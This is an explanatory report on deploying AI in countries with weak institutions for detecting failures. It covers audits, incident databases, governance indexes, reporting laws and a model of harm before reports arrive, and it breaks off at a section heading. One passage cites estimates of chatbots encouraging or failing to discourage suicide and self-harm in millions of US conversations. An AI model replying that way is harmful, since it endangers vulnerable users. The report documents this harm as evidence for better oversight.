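# Deploying capable AI where institutions for detecting its failures are weak

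## How product failures are normally noticed, and where AI is spreading without that

Most product failures become known because a regulator collects accident reports, a court hears an injured customer's case, or a newspaper follows up a complaint. The maker then has to explain or repair the product. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now reach hundreds of millions of people in countries where such institutions are few or have never dealt with this kind of software. Anyone who deploys or funds an AI system there has to work out in advance who would notice if it failed.

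### Terms

Failure here means that an AI system gives wrong, harmful or unusable results in use, or that people manage to use it for harm. "Incident" is a narrower term for an event in which the system harmed someone or contributed to harm. A chatbot that names the wrong dose has failed, but if a nurse catches the error before it causes harm, there is no incident.

The developer is the company that builds the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that puts a system into use with the public, such as a clinic network, a bank or a ministry. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT directly to consumers. A funder, such as a development bank, an aid agency or a foundation, pays for a deployment and may have more leverage over it than any local regulator. A detecting institution is any body that notices, records or investigates product failures, whether or not that is its official purpose.

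People use "audit" for anything from a questionnaire to a forensic examination. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reserves the word for a structured, independent assessment of one specific system, in use or nearly so, that examines its training data, behaviour or effects and produces documented findings. The paper was written for Eticas, which carries out such audits and benefits from demand for them, but the strict definition is useful. An independent audit is second-party if the client commissions it, as the Inter-American Development Bank did for Robot Laura, software that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will get worse. It is third-party if outsiders start it, as a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires did with a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta.

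### What makes failures visible

Eight functions do most of the detecting in countries where product safety works tolerably well. Each has its own blind spot.

| Function | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints offices | Harm that the victim notices and can describe, such as a wrong bill or a refused benefit | Harm that victims never connect with the product; people who do not know the office exists |
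| Mandatory reports by firms or professionals | Serious events inside organisations that already keep records | Events that staff do not recognise, or that a firm prefers to file under another name |
| Registries of products and their users | Slow patterns across many people, and who needs a warning | Anything outside the registry's fields; products that nobody registered |
| Audits | Errors that no single user can see, such as worse results for one group | Changes after the audit; systems whose owners refuse access |
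| Inspections | Gaps between written rules and daily practice | Whatever happens between visits, and most faults inside software |
| Courts | Facts that an organisation would rather keep private, since judges can order disclosure | Losses too small to be worth a lawsuit; anything urgent |
| Insurers | Repeated, costly claims | People without insurance, and harm without a price |
| The press | Striking cases and concealment | Slow or scattered harm; places and languages with few reporters |

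These functions depend on one another. In Buenos Aires, the law allowed a facial recognition system to search only for people on a list of fugitives. Anyone whose data the system queried improperly would probably not have known, so a complaints office would have received no complaints. Two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge, and court-ordered technical examinations documented queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The court declared the system unconstitutional. That result required organisations willing to sue, a judge with the power to compel access, and experts able to interpret what was disclosed.

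If one of these is missing, the others may stop working. In the Indian state of Telangana, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a government system that decides which records in different databases belong to the same person. Amnesty could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. Eticas got broad access to data, under a confidentiality agreement, when it audited a Latin American government's child-welfare model. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it, so neither the families nor the press could use the findings.

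Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that proposals for AI safety tend to presuppose working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet connections, formal jobs that generate records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Transparency reports are a reasonable instrument where such institutions "convert disclosure into consequences", but without them a report only discloses. Records matter because a market trader with no payslips or bank statements has little evidence to prove that a credit score is wrong.

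### Poverty, missing laws and missing detection

Being poor, having no AI law, and having institutions that cannot detect failures are different conditions, though people often treat them as one. They overlap in practice, but a deployer who mistakes one for another will misjudge the risk.

Poverty makes detection harder to pay for, but poor people's problems are sometimes very well documented. The research group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment guarantee and documented delays and rejections, broken down by caste. In the same country, Amnesty could not get access to Samagra Vedika. The ability to detect failures varies by sector and by state within a country, and national income is a poor guide to it.

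Having an AI law is also different from being able to act on AI failures. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, describes Singapore as having voluntary frameworks, testing tools and rules for particular sectors, but no comprehensive AI statute. The United States relies on existing regulators with expertise in their own fields. In both countries, a regulator of medicines or banks can act on a faulty product whether or not the law mentions AI. The reverse case is more dangerous for a deployer, because a country that passes an AI act with risk tiers and reporting duties but has nobody to read the reports will look well governed from abroad.

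Rich countries have gaps too. Oweke points to the AI that European authorities use in border and asylum systems to check identities, assess credibility and detect lies. A person wrongly returned to an unsafe country is very unlikely to complain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the AI safety institutes governments have recently founded study the most advanced models and are not set up to monitor systems already in use, in rich countries or anywhere else. But rich countries, they argue, also have other layers of scrutiny, so if one body misses a failure, another has a fair chance of catching it. In most of the countries they studied, the institutes and similar bodies are the only layer.

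Their claim is based largely on what Eticas could find in public, which would not include unpublished inspections or quiet corrections by a ministry.

### Where AI is spreading

The broadest measure of AI use is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (software that produces text, images or code on request) in a given period. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives figures up to March 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Microsoft's second-quarter results in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

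| Period | Global North | Global South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% |

The Global South is falling further behind the Global North in its rate of generative AI use, with the gap growing from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in about a year. But the South has more users. For the world average to be 18.8%, about four fifths of working-age people must live in what Microsoft calls the Global South, and the 16.2% of them who use generative AI make up roughly two thirds of all users. A group that large must include China, so the label doesn't imply that a country's institutions are weak. Still, most people who use generative AI live outside the countries where most of the auditors work.

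AI use has grown quickly in some middle-income countries. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose in relative terms by 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and about 25% in Vietnam and Cambodia. Microsoft attributes this partly to better performance in local languages. South Africa has the highest share in Africa, at 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Davison (2026), in *SA’s AI future is leaving millions behind*.

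Use remains low in the poorest countries. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), a World Bank publication, compares visits to ChatGPT per internet user as of May 2025. High-income countries had nearly 50 times as many as low-income countries and 8 times as many as lower-middle-income ones. The paper reports that under 10% of working-age people use AI in most of sub-Saharan Africa. That figure also comes from Microsoft's method, so it is not an independent check, and the method is weakest in this region. Microsoft starts with activity on its own platforms and adjusts for devices, internet access and population. Where it has too little data, it assigns a country the average of its region, so several sub-Saharan countries have identical values, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026)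 points out.

Estimates of AI use in the same country can differ widely. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults had used an AI tool in the past month with another major report that put Kenyan use at 8.7%. Part of the gap must exist because the survey leaves out everyone who is offline. A deployer planning for Kenya should treat neither number as the size of the market.

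India is the largest case. Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said in November 2026 that the country has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other and that their number had doubled since January. He gave no total (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026), but OpenAI had cited more than 100 million in February, so 200 million is a fair guess. Low prices contributed much to this growth. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, reports that OpenAI introduced a plan at under five dollars a month in August 2025, then gave a free year of it to anyone in India who signed up from 4 November that year. Singh expects the next users to depend on Hindi and regional languages, voice and cheap Android phones.

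When a developer offers AI to a whole national market, no clinic, bank or ministry stands between the developer and the user, as one would in an ordinary deployment, so no local organisation has a reason to keep records of what goes wrong. The same is true of software that comes with the phone. eMarketer's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* puts the Chinese company DeepSeek's market share at 11% to 14% in parts of Africa, including Ethiopia and Uganda, at the end of 2025. Its chatbot is free, and in several regions it appears to come preloaded on Chinese smartphones or built deeply into them.

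Governments also use AI on people who have not chosen it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, drawing on 2024 research by Smart, report 234 documented algorithms in Latin America's public sector, mostly in social protection, health, education, justice and public security. The researchers who found them often could not establish which agency ran a system, how well it worked or whether it was still running. The count is therefore a minimum for systems on record, and it is unclear how many are in use today. No comparable count exists for Africa or for South and Southeast Asia. Derechos Digitales' *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) examined ten Latin American cases closely, in fields from employment services to criminal justice, and found that poor data quality was common.

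The number of systems also does not show how many people each one affects. The child-welfare model that Eticas audited covers 3.9 million children and produces new priority lists for local offices every month. Hundreds of public systems are on record, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard could find fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Spending plans do not suggest that this will change quickly. Brazil has committed about $4.25 billion to AI through 2028, of which less than 0.5%, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

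### What an absence of reports means

Few reports of harm come out of many of these places, but harm could still be common there. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public incident database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, and someone has to make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

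Losses at these filters multiply. Suppose a harmful event has an 80% chance of passing each filter in one country and a 50% chance in another. Then 26% of the first country's harms reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the second's. If forty people are harmed in each country, the chance that no report gets through is about one in 190,000 in the first and 53% in the second. An absence of reports is therefore strong evidence against harm on that scale in the first country, but hardly any evidence in the second. The numbers are invented, and real cases are not independent (one good reporter can uncover all forty at once), but moderate differences at each filter can be enough to produce a large gap in reporting.

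The filters also favour certain kinds of harm. Sudden, dramatic injuries to articulate English speakers in regulated industries are the most likely to get through, and slow, scattered harms to people in remote places are the least likely. The large databases depend on news coverage, which skews what they contain. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures, warns that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children but includes no child's own account. It also has little on harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because these seldom produce an event that anyone could report.

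Many of the harms that worry Orembo are gradual in this way, such as credit scoring that quietly shuts informal workers out of borrowing, or a welfare system that offers no appeal. Even an acute harm can fail to pass the second filter. She cites a United Nations scientific panel that described machine translations rendering "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A patient who follows such an instruction and falls ill will probably blame the illness, the medicine or the clinic, and may not suspect the translation software.

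Few people in the poorest countries use AI, so fewer failures occur there, which could explain some of the lack of reports. This is a partial explanation for consumer chatbots in much of sub-Saharan Africa. It doesn't explain the lack of reports in India, and it explains little about public systems that score people who have never opened a chatbot. Testing it properly also requires knowing how many people use AI. A handful of incident reports from Kenya would imply a much higher rate of reported failures per user if 8.7% of people used AI than if nearly everyone online did.

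## Checking what a country's institutions can detect

A deployer can find out before launch which failures anyone in a given country would notice, mostly through visits and phone calls. Because the ability to detect failures varies so much between sectors and regions, a health deployer will learn more from surveying one province's clinics than from surveying the whole nation. It also helps to ask about a specific failure. Suppose a network of clinics offers parents a free chatbot, built on an American company's model, and in one regional language it gives twice the correct dose of paracetamol for infants. Over three months, twelve babies suffer serious liver damage. An official asked who would detect this has to name an office or admit that there isn't one, whereas an official asked about "AI oversight" will probably describe the national strategy.

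### Six questions about one case

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists the six filters between a harm and a public database, but does not specify who does the work at each. For the clinic chatbot, it would be roughly these people.

| Filter | Who does the work | What to ask them | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Clinics and laboratories | How many infants with liver damage did you see last year? | Nobody has counted |
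| Attribution | Doctors, pharmacists, the deployer's engineers | Do you ask parents where they got the dose? Who can read the chatbot's logs in this language? | We treat the child and don't ask; the logs are abroad |
| Recording | Hospital records staff, the deployer | Show me the form. Where would you write this down, and how long do you keep it? | It would go under "medication error" |
| Disclosure and reporting | The regulator's safety desk, professional bodies, local reporters | Who sent you the last report of this kind, and what happened to that person? | The last one came years ago; staff need the ministry's permission to talk |
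| Capture by a database | Journalists, researchers, volunteer contributors | When did a story in this language last reach an incident database? | Only the local radio station would cover it |
| Scope | Regulators' lawyers, database editors | Would this count as an incident under your rules? | No personal data leaked, so it isn't ours |

Detection would most likely fail at attribution in this case. A doctor who sees a poisoned baby and a parent holding a paracetamol bottle will naturally conclude that the parent made a mistake. Unless the doctor asks where the parent got the dose, and someone can then check what the chatbot wrote, all twelve cases will be recorded as parents' mistakes.

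A deployer who only wants to repair the chatbot needs the first four filters to work and needs to receive the report. Capture and scope matter to the next deployer, who would want to know that this model gets doses wrong in this language.

Scope comes last in the sequence, but it is worth asking about early, because an office without jurisdiction will turn away even a well-documented report. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reviews India's telecommunications, cybersecurity and data protection rules. It finds reporting duties for attacks and data breaches, but none for an AI system that performs badly or treats some customers worse than others. For example, an operator whose AI spam filter blocks legitimate messages has no duty to report it, because there was no intruder and no data leaked. Agarwal works at India's Department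 of Telecommunications, which makes the finding more credible than an outsider's reading would be.

Much of Africa probably has the same gap. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36 of the continent's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A data protection authority can do little about a chatbot that gives parents the wrong dose but handles their data properly. It may be able to do more about a credit score. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, for instance, lets people contest decisions that a machine made alone.

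### What Africa's share of recorded incidents means

African countries accounted for on average about 1.3% of the incidents in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database. These figures come from *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the monitor, while the database relies on reports from contributors.

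Low use of AI explains some of this. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of humanity. If they use AI at about half the world's rate, they make up about 9% of users, and a proportionate share of incidents would be the same. But AI users in poor countries also seem to use it much less often, as the World Bank's comparison of ChatGPT visits suggested. A share proportionate to conversations rather than users might be only a few percent. The low shares alone therefore don't prove that Africans report less of the harm done to them.

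The disagreement between the two collections is better evidence. Africa's share of incidents is three times as large in the AI Incident Database as in the OECD monitor, although both cover the same years. Their definitions of an incident differ slightly, but most of the gap must come from how they gather reports. The OECD monitor uses a language model to sort clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform. Editors of the AI Incident Database also scan African news outlets and fact-checking services, so they find more African incidents.

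Both sources record very few African incidents. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and the database 1,460. Applying the African shares to those totals gives roughly 120 and 60 incidents, or one per country every three to six years. Iradukunda notes that most of them are deepfakes, scams and other harms that happen in public view. Faulty credit scores and wrong doses in clinics hardly appear. Low use of AI explains the low total more easily than it explains this mix.

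A few people can change these figures. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named contributors accounted for about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024, and that the most common sources were American and British news outlets. By 2026 the database had 123 named contributors, but a country with one active contributor could still look more dangerous than a neighbour with none. A deployer should therefore read a country's total as a measure of who is looking for incidents there.

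### What country indexes measure

Several organisations publish scores for AI governance, which a funder comparing twenty countries can use to learn which laws and bodies exist. They are much less useful for judging whether anyone would hear of the twelve babies.

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability, by government or anyone else. Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories examined: government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. The evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023, so some countries will have made progress since. The study also accepted weak evidence, since part of Kenya's credit rests on a passage in its digital masterplan that calls for a future AI plan.

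That result came from the first edition of an index whose second edition is more thorough. In the second, *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) covered 135 countries up to September 2025 and looked for signs that governments had carried out their plans. They found such signs in 55% of the cases where a framework existed, and in 45% in the Global South. Even those percentages overstate how much governments have done, because a workshop counts as implementation. They found training courses and workshops in 70 countries, independent oversight bodies in 28, and systems for monitoring and evaluation in 22. Only 18% of countries require public disclosure of the algorithms that government uses.

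The researchers worked from public evidence, and *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the methodology paper, states that the scores don't cover whether the measures work. The index also penalizes governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance, and the researchers found credible evidence of such uses in 35 countries, including Australia, Canada and Germany. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that, because the index relies on public evidence, open countries may be penalized for being easier to investigate, while abuses elsewhere go unreported.

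The AGILE Index has a similar weakness. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 countries scores out of 100 on four pillars.

| Pillar | High-income average | Middle-income average |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |

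The 20-point gap in instruments reflects differences in strategies, laws, standards and official bodies. A country earns the full 100 points on one indicator just by having a national strategy, which all 40 countries have. Middle-income countries score slightly higher on effectiveness, but none of that pillar's indicators concerns how failures are handled. They include public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers and the number of open models released. Middle-income countries also do well on environment, which Zeng and colleagues attribute partly to "lower AI risk exposure". Their incident data come from the OECD monitor, and those counts appear to affect the score. If so, a country gains points when nobody reports its incidents.

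Some of these assessments include few of the poorest countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds the high-income ones substantially better prepared, but only three are lower-middle-income or low-income. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) objects more broadly that such indexes assess the state and leave out households. A government can win a seat on an international standards body without its citizens being any better able to understand or use the resulting standard.

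Staffing gaps are the hardest to see in a country's documents. Chowdhury and Das (2026) draw on their years in Bangladesh's civil service in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. Chowdhury and Das expect one of these, a data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning. Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023 at an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years, and had raised $1.2 million by the end of that year. As of April 2026, neither Rwanda nor Ghana had opened its planned Responsible AI Office, and Indonesia had yet to set up the ethics council in its 2020 strategy. Although the article's title calls them laws, most of these documents are policies and strategies, which are not binding.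 The European Union has had trouble too. Only eight of its 27 member states had formally named their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that national AI strategies are spreading fastest among lower-income economies, so there will be more such cases. A deployer should ask for the name of the person who would open the file on the twelve babies, and call that person.

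### Laws that require incident reports

The clinic's chatbot runs on an American model, which the developer probably also sells in Europe. European laws might therefore require the developer to report what happened, even if the babies' country has no such law.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start | Harm in another country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU fundamental-rights law | August 2026 in the original text | Not covered: the report goes to the member state where the incident occurred |
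| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones | The same kinds of incident | August 2025 | Arguable: the article doesn't name a place |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 | Possibly covered: the victims need not be Californian |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Similar to California | 2027 | Probably as in California |

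In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Anyone relying on an Article 73 report would need to confirm the date now in force for that type of system.

None of these laws does much for the twelve babies. Article 73 doesn't apply, because the harm occurred outside the EU. The case also falls below California's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Article 55 is the most likely to apply, because on a generous reading it covers serious harm to health wherever the patient lives. But the developer would first have to learn about the babies, which depends on the same doctors and forms as before. The report would then go to the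 EU's AI Office, which has no duty to publish it or pass it on to the clinic's government.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* states that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or even encouraged reports of AI incidents. That looks slightly too strong, because Vietnam's AI law, which its parliament passed in December 2025, appears to require reports of serious incidents. Other countries may also have added such rules since, as more than ten of the AGILE Index's 40 countries were drafting general AI laws in 2025.

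Most countries will have to rely on what they can require of organisations within their reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that governments without a leading AI developer of their own have to work through the deployer, the purchaser, the platform or a firm that a regulator already supervises. For the chatbot, that organisation is the clinic network. A local office can demand the network's records even if the developer does not respond, provided the clinics have kept them.

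### How medical regulators score

An existing regulator of medical products may be more promising than an AI law. Major jurisdictions accept a definition of a medical device that includes software for diagnosis or treatment, so a chatbot that gives dosing advice might qualify, depending on its stated purpose.

The WHO fact sheet *Critical call* (2024) shows how far African regulators could help detect failures. Forty authorities answered questions about how they oversee medical devices, and 34 countries had an authority responsible for them. Oversight was weaker after sale than at market entry. Of the regulators, 67.5% said they apply every recommended requirement for placing devices on the market, such as registering importers, 65% had a system for reporting serious adverse events, and half had an alert system. Only 27.5% (11 of the 40) reported all the elements of monitoring devices after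 sale, and 30% had no such monitoring.

WHO collected these figures in two rounds, in 2019–20 and 2023, and for 21 of the 40 countries the only answers are from the first. The regulators were also reporting on themselves. Namibia is listed both among the countries with no device authority and among the eleven with complete monitoring after sale, and nobody seems to have visited to see which is true.

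WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool is more demanding, and the fact sheet recommends that governments use it for devices. Assessors rate the maturity of each of a regulator's functions, such as licensing, inspection and safety monitoring, on four levels. At level 1 some elements of a system exist, and at level 3 the system is stable and works well. The regulator first assesses itself, then WHO's team checks its answers against evidence. The assessment produces a score and a list of things to fix.

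A deployer can use this approach for the six filters. An office would score 0 if nobody accepts the task, 1 if a document assigns it, and 2 if there are staff, a form and a way to complain in the local language. It would score 3 only if the staff can show a real case they handled in the past year. Most of the evidence in the country indexes is about the difference between 0 and 1, but the difference between 1 and 3 matters more for the babies.

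The lowest score should count for more than the average because a report has to get through all six filters. Indexes that average their categories hide a single weak one.

### Following the case through the offices

The most direct check is a functional test, in which someone takes an imagined failure and tries to report it through the country's real offices. For the chatbot, the tester starts where a parent would, at the clinic's front desk, speaking the regional language. From there the tester goes only where people send them, recording the time, the cost and each official's name. The test ends when the tester reaches someone who can order a correction or has nowhere further to go.

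The tester should say that it is an exercise, since a false report of twelve injured babies would waste a doctor's time and might start a panic. Agarwal and Nene set a small precedent for testing with a real report when, for their study, they submitted an incident to each of two public databases to learn how the process worked. The OECD monitor would have been harder to test because it took no public submissions at the time.

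A test like this finds problems that no index covers, such as a phone number that nobody answers, a form that exists only in English, or an office that closed last year. But it follows only one failure along one path, and another tester on another day might meet a more helpful clerk. Officials who know that a foreign funder is behind the question will also give their best answer. It helps if the tester is a local person with an ordinary phone and no letter of introduction, and asks each office to describe its last real case. It also helps to run at least one more test with a slower harm, such as a credit score that quietly turns down market traders, because an office that handles infant poisonings well may not know how to handle that kind of complaint.

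Indexes are cheap, cover many countries and come out regularly, so they are reasonable for drawing up a shortlist. Nobody seems to have compared their scores with functional test results, so it is unclear how often the two agree. Where they conflict, the deployer should rely on the test, because it at least covers the offices that would handle the case.

Where the trail stops also shows how much the deployer can fix before launch. If the clinic never asks where parents got the dose, adding a question to the intake form may be enough. But if no office has the power to act, the deployer can't change that in a few months and has to assume that any failure will continue unless it finds the failure itself.

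## Estimating how many people are harmed before anyone notices

A deployer that must rely on other people's reports can estimate in advance how much harm will occur before those reports arrive. The estimate depends mostly on the reporting rate, the share of harmful events that lead to a usable report to someone who can act.

### A simple model

Suppose people use a system N times a month and each use has a probability p of harming someone, which makes N × p harmful events a month on average. An event is reported only if it passes every filter between the harm and a report, so the reporting rate, r, is the product of the filters' pass rates. On average, N × p × r reports arrive each month.

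Starting an investigation may take more than one report, so let k be the number needed. The k-th report arrives after k / (N × p × r) months on average. Harmful events occur at a rate of N × p per month, so N and p cancel out, and the expected number of harmful events by then is k / r.

The number of harmful events before the k-th report therefore doesn't depend on how popular the system is or how often it fails, though a popular system reaches that number sooner.

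In an invented example, a clinic assistant is used a million times a month in each of two countries. One answer in 10,000 is harmful, so it causes 100 harmful events a month in each country. The deployer investigates after five reports. The last filter here is whether a report reaches someone who can act on it, which replaces capture by a public database.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
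| Detection | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attribution to the assistant | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Receipt by someone who can act | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reporting rate r | 0.05 | 0.00012 |
| Reports a month | 5 | 0.012 |
| Time until the fifth report | 1 month | about 35 years |
| Harmful events by then | 100 | about 41,700 |

Country B is between two and a half and five times worse at each step, which makes it more than 400 times worse overall.

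These are averages, and the actual numbers can vary a lot by chance. In Country A, the fifth report would usually come after between 40 and 180 harmful events. The calculation also treats events as independent, which isn't always true. Nobody runs the same model for 35 years. If the deployer in Country B replaces it after one year, there will have been about 1,200 harmful events, with an 87% chance that none of them was reported.

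Small changes help a lot when r is this low. If Country B's clinics started asking parents where they got the dose, and that raised attribution from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected harm before the fifth report would fall from 41,700 events to 8,300. Investigating after the first report instead of the fifth would have the same effect. Doing both would reduce the expected harm to about 1,700 events.

### Reporting rates in medicine

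There is no good measurement of r for AI systems. Incident databases can't supply one because they count reports, not the total number of harms. Medicine offers better evidence because researchers can search patients' records for harm and then check how much of it was reported to the authorities.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) gathered 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions researchers found had never reached the official reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In studies of particular serious reactions, the median was 85%. r is therefore about 0.06 in general and 0.15 for those serious reactions, so Country A is fairly typical of medicine.

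Even a dramatic injury can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme.

Making reports compulsory doesn't always work either. Canada has required hospitals to report serious adverse drug events since December 2019. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) examined 500 randomly chosen patient records from a Quebec heart and lung hospital, half from before the law and half from after. It found 302 serious events and no sign that the hospital had reported any of them. The hospital did send 76 reports in the law's first two years, when it had about 32,000 hospitalisations.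 If the sample is typical, there were roughly 20,000 serious events in those hospitalisations, which would make r about 0.004. The true rate is probably higher, because the Canadian definition counts anything bad that happens to a patient on medication as an adverse event unless there is proof of another cause.

Reports of a fault sometimes reach only someone who can fix that one machine. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed a representative sample of hospitals about problems with ten medical devices. Hospitals reported 51% of the problems to someone outside the hospital, according to GAO (1987), and 83% of those reports were oral. Most went to the manufacturer or distributor. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that 99% of the problems never reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator that could have warned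 other hospitals. Hospitals were especially likely to report a problem when the device was under warranty or a service contract, presumably because they wanted it repaired. A clinic that gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may likewise phone the help desk and tell no one else.

Staff also disagree with outside reviewers about what counts as harm. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) traced harm that reviewers had found among hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that the hospitals' own systems had missed half of it, down from the 86% HHS OIG gave in 2012. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals also failed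 to report some of the harm they did capture. Of 94 captured events, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 to an outside authority. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported five.

There is less evidence from poorer countries. Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, pooled 19 surveys of health workers, 18 of them from India. About 94% of the workers agreed that reporting problems with medical devices makes patients safer, and 45% had come across such a problem, but only 17% had ever reported one.

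In Ghana, Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), whose paper is also called *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, traced the reports from one municipality between 2015 and 2019. Health workers recorded about 1,230 suspected reactions, but the national centre received 36 of them, or 3%. Nearly all the missing reports came from mass programmes such as school deworming and reached the municipal health office, which never forwarded them. If it had, the municipality would have met the World Health Organization's target for the number of reports every year.

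Ghana's 3% covers only the last part of the reporting process, because someone had already noticed each reaction, suspected the medicine and written it down. If those earlier steps worked as badly as in Country B, which is hypothetical but not absurd, the overall rate would be 0.00018.

Harm from an AI system may well be harder to detect than harm from a medicine, at least at first, because hospitals record the drugs they give each patient but doctors have no list of the chatbots a patient's parent consulted.

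### Fast adoption

Although N does not appear in k / r, fast adoption still matters once reports arrive, because the deployer has to confirm the fault, repair it and reach the users. If that takes L months, another N × p × L harmful events occur. For the clinic assistant, three months would add 300 in either country. In Country A that is three times the harm done before the fifth report, so a faster repair would prevent more harm than better reporting. In Country B, 300 is small next to the 41,700 harmful events before the fifth report, so better reporting should come first. But if use has grown to eight million a month by the time the deployer starts work, the same three months would add 2,400 harmful events.

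Harmful replies can increase even as models become safer, if use grows fast enough. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations on the subject that included such replies fell from about 60% to a third, but the total number of these conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million.

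Growth in use can also lower r, because an office with a fixed staff can handle only so many reports. Suppose the office in Country A can handle five a month, which is exactly what it receives. If use grows tenfold, 50 reports arrive and the office still handles five, so r falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The office still takes a month to handle five reports, but 1,000 harmful events now occur in that month instead of 100. In general, once reports exceed the office's limit of C a month, r becomes C / (N × p).

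GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that the FDA's system for processing reports of medical device problems could not handle the volume and types of reports it received, even though only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to hear from reported in any given year.

### Harm that also has other causes

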